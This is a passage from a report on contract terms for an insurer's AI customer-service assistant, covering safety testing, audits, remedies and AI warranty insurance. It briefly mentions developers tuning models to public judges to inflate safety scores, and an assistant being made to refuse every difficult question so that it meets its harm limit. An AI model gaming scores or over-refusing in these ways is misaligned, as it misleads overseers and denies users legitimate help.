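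The proposal covers only papers submitted to the conference, and the confidential reviews would start with at most five papers a cycle. It would not apply to a developer that published its claims only in a system card. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that AI companies want the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of some research, but it is less convincing for commercial safety reports.

The insurer and the seller could apply the same idea in their contract without waiting for a conference to adopt it. They could agree that the seller may keep a test secret from the neutral expert, but then can't use that test's result in a dispute.

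### Who holds the test conversations

The parties can retest the claim on a public test set, a sealed set held by a third party, or a fresh sample of conversations. Each suits a different part of the insurer's contract.

| | Public set | Sealed set | Fresh sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can repeat the test | Anyone | The holder | Anyone with the recorded sample can mark it again, but a new sample will differ |
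| Can the seller prepare for the items? | Yes | Not before their first use | No, if the parties draw them afterwards |
| Main weakness | The score may reflect memory | The buyer must trust the holder | Chance and changes in the callers affect the result |
| Best use for the insurer | Checking that two test programs give the same score | Attack tests and tests of new models | The monthly rate |

Publishing a test lets outsiders repeat it and find its mistakes, as happened with MMLU. But Maple and colleagues point out that developers can tune their models to a public judge as well as to public prompts, to raise scores without making the models safer. MLCommons's general safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, split between a public practice set and a private official set. The consortium keeps the exact attacks secret in its newer benchmark of jailbreaks, which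 are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine these attacks under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has reviewed how the attacks work.

A sealed test can still be inaccurate. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic judge's error rate is still above target, and they are withholding each system's results by type of harm until they can give margins of error. The insurer should ask the same questions about a sealed test as about a public one, including how many independent conversations it contains and how often its judge is wrong.

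Testing a hosted assistant with a sealed set also makes the set less secret, because the conversations pass through the seller's and the developer's computers. The holder should retire each conversation after one use. If an attack test uses 40 scenarios and the holder has written 200, the parties can run five tests before they need new scenarios.

### Terms that forbid testing

None of this helps the insurer if it isn't allowed to run the tests, and most of the developers in *Silent Updates* had terms that might forbid it. Such terms can also let a developer keep poor results from the public. For the eight open-weight models in MLCommons's jailbreak benchmark, a developer could refuse publication only if its licence or terms prohibited benchmarking, and none refused.

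A ban is least likely to cover the monthly count, which uses ordinary conversations and no test prompts. A broadly worded clause might still cover it, so the contract should say that marking those conversations is allowed. A ban is much more likely to cover the attack test, because its 500 messages are meant to make the assistant misbehave. The developer's security staff may not be able to tell them from a real attack, and if the developer suspended the seller's account, every policyholder would lose the assistant.

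The seller can't waive the developer's terms, so it should get the developer's written permission before it promises an attack test. The tester should use a separate account. If the developer later withdraws permission, the seller should have to find another lawful way to run the test or stop relying on its earlier score.

Sellers have fair reasons for some restrictions. A heavy test can slow the service for other customers, and published attack prompts can help criminals. The insurer can agree to limit the number of messages and keep the results confidential, as long as it may show them to the expert, an arbitrator, a court or a regulator. It shouldn't accept a complete ban on the tests, because then it could never show that the promises about attacks were false.

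### Auditing the model's developer

The neutral expert can examine the seller's records but has no right to enter the offices of the model's developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. They report that most outside assessments currently rely on public information and products. When developers allow deeper access, they usually do so under private contracts and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

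The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which Brundage and colleagues call the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors need more private information and examine the whole company as well as its models. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

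Auditors might need access to the inside of the model, its training process, records of how the company uses its computers, governance documents and staff. How much access they need would depend on the audit's scope and level of assurance. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Some of the plan's co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business from it, but their case for outside checks doesn't depend on who does the work.

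An audit like this could show whether the developer reported its own tests honestly and whether it changed the model without telling customers, which the insurer can't easily find out by itself. It wouldn't measure how often the insurer's assistant gives harmful answers. The insurer could ask for a summary of any audit the developer has had.

The most useful idea for the contract comes from Brundage and colleagues, who want every audit conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. Under a similar rule, once a new model replaced the one tested in March, the seller could no longer cite the March result as evidence about the current assistant.

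### A false claim or a disappointing result

Disputes often begin with a business problem, but a failed purchase doesn't necessarily mean the seller broke a promise. Scott's *When AI Performance Becomes a Legal Dispute* gives the example of a clothing shop that buys software to recommend sizes. Customers who use the software still return many clothes, so the shop concludes it doesn't work. But customers who ask for help with sizes may be harder to fit than those who don't.

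Suppose the insurer bought its assistant hoping for fewer complaints, but complaints rose by 20% in the first six months. Scott suggests six questions for separating this disappointment from the technical claim.

| Scott's question | The insurer's case |
|---|---|
| What was the model supposed to predict? | The assistant answers questions and predicts nothing about complaints. The seller promised a limit on harmful answers. |
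| How was it validated? | The March test counted harmful answers, so it is no evidence about complaints. |
| Were its probabilities reliable? | This matters only if the assistant states its confidence. If it says it is 80% sure, it should be right about 80% of the time. |
| Did it work for the relevant groups? | The extra complaints may come mainly from Spanish speakers, who have their own limit. |
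| Was there a live comparison? | No. Every policyholder got the assistant at once. |
| Did the environment change? | Yes. The insurer tightened its rules for approving treatment in June. |

The insurer could have got better evidence by offering the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its policyholders for three months and comparing the two groups' complaints. The tighter rules would have affected both groups, so a clear difference between them would probably have come from the assistant. Comparing policyholders who chose to use it with those who didn't would have given much weaker evidence, because people with a difficult claim may be more likely to seek help.

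The seller promised only to limit harmful answers, and the monthly count tests that promise directly, without a comparison group. That experiment would be central to the dispute if the seller had promised to reduce complaints. The insurer may have a good reason not to renew, but the extra complaints aren't evidence of a breach unless they reveal harmful answers that the count missed.

Complaints might fall because the assistant is quick and polite, even though 3% of its conversations contain harmful advice. A policyholder who gets the wrong claim deadline may not discover the mistake until the insurer rejects the claim months later. The insurer should therefore keep counting failures even when its customers seem happy.

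## Remedies, exclusions and insurance

Suppose the final count for October is 33 failures in 2,000 conversations, so the seller has broken its promise. The remedy clause determines what the insurer gets, but the insurer's schedule leaves that clause open. Sellers prefer to offer a discount on the next bill, but one bad answer about chest pain could cost the insurer far more than the discount is worth.

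### Corrections, credits and the right to leave

The insurer most urgently needs a safer assistant. The seller can fix the cause, if it can find it, or restore the last version that passed its tests. The model contract by Bridge and colleagues lets the customer keep the prior version only when the provider proposes a harmful change, so the insurer should ask for the earlier version after any proved breach.

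A service credit is a discount the customer gets when the provider misses a service level. The model contract sets credits as a share of the monthly fee, which is a hypothetical $20,000 here.

| Availability in the month | Credit | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Between 99.5% and 99.9% | 10% | $2,000 |
| Between 99.0% and 99.5% | 25% | $5,000 |
| Below 99.0% | 50% | $10,000 |

These credits apply only to availability. The insurer would receive $10,000 for just over seven hours of unscheduled downtime in a month, but no credit for a month in which one conversation in 50 contained a harmful answer.

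If the provider misses any other service level in two consecutive periods, the customer may terminate and recover its prepaid fees for the unused time. Requiring the breaches to be consecutive makes termination much less likely. Under the insurer's monthly counts, an assistant that failed in 1.5% of conversations would have about a 46% chance of going a year without breaches in two consecutive months. If the insurer could terminate after breaches in any two months out of twelve, the chance of a year passing without that right arising would fall to about 10%. A seller with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would have only about a 0.2% risk of losing the contract under that rule in a year.

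A refund may not help the insurer much, because it would still have 10,000 chats a month to answer while it looked for another seller. In a note on infringement claims, Bridge and colleagues warn that a refund is often inadequate for a customer that has built its systems around a service, and they suggest asking for help with the transition.

Bridge and colleagues also provide that credits are not the customer's exclusive remedy, so the customer can still claim damages for "material or repeated failures". They call this wording critical because providers typically argue that credits should be the only remedy.

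### Damages and their limits

Under section 2-714 of the Uniform Commercial Code, reproduced in the Illinois General Assembly's *Buyer's damages for breach in regard to accepted goods*, a buyer of goods that fall short of a warranty can normally recover the difference between their actual value and the value they would have had as warranted. Both values are measured at the time of acceptance, so the rule is hard to apply to an AI assistant that gets worse in its tenth month.

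One way to estimate the difference is to calculate the cost of making up for the defect. If the insurer's staff had to check half of the month's 10,000 conversations, at three minutes each and $40 an hour, the assistant would be worth $10,000 a month less than the one the seller warranted. In a proper case the buyer can also recover consequential damages, which are further losses resulting from the breach, such as a settlement with an injured policyholder.

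Sellers can contract out of most of this under section 2-719, reproduced with commentary in the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Contractual modification or limitation of remedy*. The contract may limit the buyer to repair or a refund, but the buyer keeps the other remedies unless the contract expressly makes the limited one exclusive. It may also exclude consequential damages unless the exclusion is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. Courts presume an exclusion is unconscionable when it covers personal injury from consumer goods, but not when the loss is commercial. The insurer is a business, so a court would probably treat its settlement with a policyholder as a commercial loss and enforce the exclusion. According to the Kansas commentary, a clause limiting remedies need not be conspicuous, unlike a disclaimer of warranties.

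The buyer regains the Code's ordinary remedies if an exclusive remedy "fail[s] of its essential purpose". The commentary's example is a seller that promises to repair a product but, after several attempts, cannot or will not do so. If correction was the insurer's only remedy, and the seller rewrote the instructions three times without bringing the failure rate below 2%, a court could let the insurer claim damages. A credit is less likely to fail in this way, because the seller can always pay it. The insurer would have to argue that a $2,000 credit was less than the minimum adequate remedy the Code's official comment requires.

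A court that sets aside the exclusive remedy may still enforce a separate exclusion of consequential damages. FindLaw's *Protecting Consequential Damages Waivers In Software License Agreements* reports that courts reach different results on this, even for licences between sophisticated businesses. The insurer should therefore make sure the contract ends the exclusion if correction fails.

A liability cap may still limit recovery. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a September 2026 post by Morgan Lewis, suggests leaving ordinary defects under the contract's general cap, with correction as the first remedy, and setting separate or higher caps for risks such as infringement and data protection. It does not mention injuries from bad advice, so the insurer would have to add those to the risks with separate or higher caps.

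### The loss from one answer

Suppose the assistant tells a man with chest pain to get approval before he calls an ambulance. He waits an hour, suffers lasting heart damage, and settles with the insurer for $3 million. The insurer can't expect to avoid responsibility by blaming the software. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that Air Canada had to honour a discount its customer service chatbot had invented.

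If the parties had extended the model contract's highest credit to safety failures, the insurer would receive $10,000, about 0.3% of its loss. With damages capped at 12 months' fees, it could recover at most $240,000, or 8%.

Raising the cap would not solve the problem, because a failure rate is a poor basis for compensating one injury, even though it is a good measure of the assistant's quality. If the count for that month was 7 in 1,000, the seller broke no promise, because the man's conversation was one of the failures that the 1% limit allows. Even if the true rate was 2%, the limit allowed about half of the month's 200 harmful conversations. The seller could argue that this one would probably have happened anyway, or at least that the insurer couldn't show otherwise.

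The man might also sue the seller. Under section 7.2 of the model contract, the customer must reimburse the provider for losses from its own customers' use of the outputs, unless they arise from the provider's breach. If the seller had kept all its promises that month, the insurer could end up paying for both of them.

The insurer could instead ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses from any level 3 answer, regardless of that month's failure rate. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous answers in 1% of the 200 monthly emergencies, and one such answer in 1,000 leads to a $3 million claim. The expected cost is $72,000 a year, or 30% of the annual fee. The seller would want to charge at least that much. The insurer is experienced in pricing risk and can work out whether bearing this one itself would be cheaper.

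### Fair exclusions and empty promises

Morgan Lewis recommends separating the risk of producing an AI deliverable from the risk of using it. The vendor is responsible for meeting the specification and for proper testing. The customer is responsible for its own data and instructions, later modifications, use outside the agreed purpose, and any review it agreed to carry out. The firm's advice covers work such as code and financial models, which a customer can check before using. The insurer's assistant answers policyholders directly, so nobody at the insurer can review an answer first, and most of the risk is in producing the answers.

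Each of the usual exclusions can protect the seller fairly or remove most of the promise, depending on its wording.

| Subject | A fair exclusion | An exclusion that empties the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Customer changes | Failures caused by the insurer's own documents or edits | All failures, if the insurer has supplied any document or instruction |
| Misuse | Users who deliberately try to make the assistant break its rules | Any use that breaches a policy the seller can rewrite |
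| New attacks | Methods published in the last 30 days | Any attack the seller had not foreseen |
| Inputs outside scope | Languages other than English and Spanish | Medical, legal or urgent questions |
| Human review | A check the insurer agreed to make and skipped | Any answer the insurer did not verify |

Bridge and colleagues warn that if the contract incorporates the provider's acceptable use policy (second row), the provider can in effect amend the contract by changing the policy. They advise getting the policy in writing before signing, and requiring either consent to material changes or a right to terminate.

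The provider's list of prohibited uses includes operating emergency services and "other services responsible for the immediate health or safety of individuals", unless the provider permits this in writing. An insurance assistant is not an emergency service, but a seller might still cite the clause after a bad answer about chest pain, so the insurer should get written permission.

The seller should have to prove that the excluded event caused the failure. Suppose the October count had been 45 failures, and the expert's replays showed that a wrong claim deadline in the insurer's document caused 7 of them. A fair exclusion would reduce the count to 38, which is still a breach. If the warranty lapsed whenever the insurer supplied a faulty document, the seller would escape responsibility for all 45.

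### Why a seller might offer a warranty

Economists have found reasons for a seller to offer a warranty even though it could avoid claims by promising nothing. Michael Spence argued in 1977 that buyers can judge a product's reliability from its guarantee, because a guarantee costs less to the maker of a product that seldom fails. If the seller agreed to pay $50,000 for each month in breach, then under the insurer's counting rules it would pay less than $600 a year on average if the assistant's true failure rate was 0.5%. At a rate of 2%, it would pay about $490,000 a year, so a seller that knew its assistant failed that often could not afford to make the same offer.

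Sanford Grossman extended this argument in 1981, reasoning that if sellers know the quality of their products and buyers can easily verify failures, the best sellers will offer full warranties. Buyers will then suspect everyone else, so the next-best sellers will have to follow, until only the worst hold out. AI sellers have not followed this pattern, probably because neither condition holds. They often don't know their failure rates in real use, and proving a failure rate takes a sample, a judge and human reviewers. But a data strategist quoted by GARP, a risk managers' association, thinks AI warranties may grow from a niche selling point into a standard expectation, as cyber insurance did.

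George Priest, also writing in 1981, argued that warranties assign each loss to the party that can prevent or insure against it more cheaply. His theory better explains the fair exclusions, because the seller can most cheaply test the filter and the insurer can most cheaply keep its claim deadlines correct. It also suggests a danger in full compensation, since an insurer certain to recover every loss would have less reason to correct its documents or send emergencies to staff. Bearing the first $100,000 of each claim would give it a reason to stay careful.

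Another objection is that sellers will promise only what is easy to measure. The insurer's failure clause has a similar problem. Outside emergencies, a refusal counts only as level 1, so the seller could meet the limit by making the assistant refuse every difficult question. Bridge and colleagues include a maximum refusal rate because overly cautious filters can make a service useless. The insurer needs one too, perhaps 3% of questions within the covered use.

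### Insuring the promise

A seller may be able to insure its warranty. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describe an arrangement in which an AI provider guarantees a level of performance and an insurer reimburses the provider for any penalties it has to pay. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, says it pioneered such cover in 2018 and sells it as aiSure. In one case, it covers the company Barker's liabilities under a warranty meant to reassure lenders and banks. Munich Re's sales pitch resembles Spence's theory, since it tells providers that a guarantee with significant compensation can replace a long trial and shorten the sales process.

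Mosaic, a specialist insurer, now sells cover with Munich Re that pays up to €15 million when a system misses an agreed accuracy target. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that the threshold is "defined individually for each risk", based on the model and the seller's guarantee. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* adds that the cover complements existing policies for outages, data breaches and negligent deployment. Armilla, another specialist, assesses a model first and pays if its performance later falls below the assessed level.

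An underwriter has to estimate how often the seller will break its promise, so a better safety test can lower the premium. Suppose the underwriter thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant's true failure rate is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 2%. If $50,000 is due for each month in breach, the expected payout is about $49,000 a year, nearly all of it from the chance that the rate is 2%. If a larger test cut that chance from 10% to 1%, the expected payout would fall to about $5,500 a year.

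Zorz (2026), in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, reports that underwriters now also ask for records of a company's bias testing and human oversight of its AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that such demands could raise standards, as they did in cybersecurity, and lists attack tests among the practices insurers should require. But Zorz's interview with David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, warns that statements in an insurance application can become warranties that the insurer later uses to deny a claim. If the seller's application repeats "3 failures in 1,000" and the count was wrong, the seller may lose its cover when a customer needs it.

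Munich Re recommends its product for frequent errors that each do little damage. Wrong claim deadlines fit that description, but the $3 million injury does not. For the injury, the seller would probably turn to its general liability policy, which may no longer cover it. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a September 2026 study of insurers' filings with American regulators by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a research institute. In January, an industry body had introduced optional exclusions for bodily injury and other harm caused by generative AI. The body's standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND had no figures on how many insurers had adopted these exclusions. One insurer, Berkley, had filed an exclusion for some specialist policies that applies to practically any use of AI.

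RAND found that a few companies expressly cover AI losses, while most have policies that neither include nor exclude them. Such policies might cover a loss, but disputes are more likely. The seller should ask for written confirmation that its policy covers injuries from the assistant's answers, because the policy may have been written before anyone had thought about them.

Experts disagree about where the AI insurance market is heading. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Allen (2026) proposes four government interventions to strengthen the American market. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh thinks broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", as quoted by Saini (2026) in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh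 CEO Says*. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that such worries will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that many existing policies cover AI liability without mentioning it, and that cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

The comparison with cyber insurance is encouraging for ordinary failures, which happen often enough for insurers to count and price, but less so for the largest losses. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, lists very large maximum losses among the main obstacles to insuring generative AI, along with large average losses and insurers' lack of information about the risks.

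### When the loss exceeds the seller's means

A promise to pay $3 million is worth little if the seller has $500,000 in the bank and no insurance. The seller's limited assets also undermine Spence's argument, because a seller that would go bankrupt anyway can offer a generous guarantee at no extra cost.

The seller's insurance helps a customer only if enough of the policy limit remains to pay its claim. Suppose the seller has 200 customers, all using the same hosted model, and a total policy limit of €15 million. If one faulty update harmed all of them and they claimed equally, each would get at most €75,000. RAND lists this dependence on common models as one way AI losses could accumulate.

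Even the largest developers may be unable to insure against their largest losses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also warns in the filing that no single insurer may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident, and that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may not either (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A warranty is therefore no substitute for preventing harm on that scale.

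The model contract's contents page lists a section on vendor insolvency, but the contract doesn't contain one. To protect itself against insolvency, the insurer could ask for a bank guarantee or hold back part of each fee until the month's count is complete. A holdback is small but reliable, because the insurer already has the money and doesn't need to sue for it.

With invented figures, the remedy clause could read:

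1. Within five working days of a proved breach, the seller will restore the last version that passed its tests or pay for staff to handle the affected conversations. It will correct the cause within 30 days.
2. The insurer will hold back 25% of each monthly fee until the count is complete, and keep it as a credit if the seller is in breach. Credits are not an exclusive remedy.
3. After breaches in any two months out of twelve, or a failed correction, the insurer may terminate. The seller will refund prepaid fees and help with the transition for three months.
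4. The seller will indemnify the insurer for policyholders' claims arising from any level 3 answer, whether or not the monthly limit was met. The insurer bears the first $100,000 of each claim, and the seller's liability is limited to $5 million a year.
5. Other damages are capped at 12 months' fees. If correction fails, the insurer may recover consequential damages up to that cap.
6. An exclusion applies only to the extent that the seller proves the excluded event caused the failure.
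7. The seller will keep $5 million of insurance reserved for claims under paragraph 4, with express cover for injuries caused by AI answers. If the cover lapses, the insurer may suspend the assistant and stop paying.

For the October breach, the insurer would keep $5,000 and get the earlier version back within five working days. For the man with chest pain, it would pay $100,000 of the $3 million settlement, and the seller's policy would pay the rest if the seller's application for that policy was accurate.
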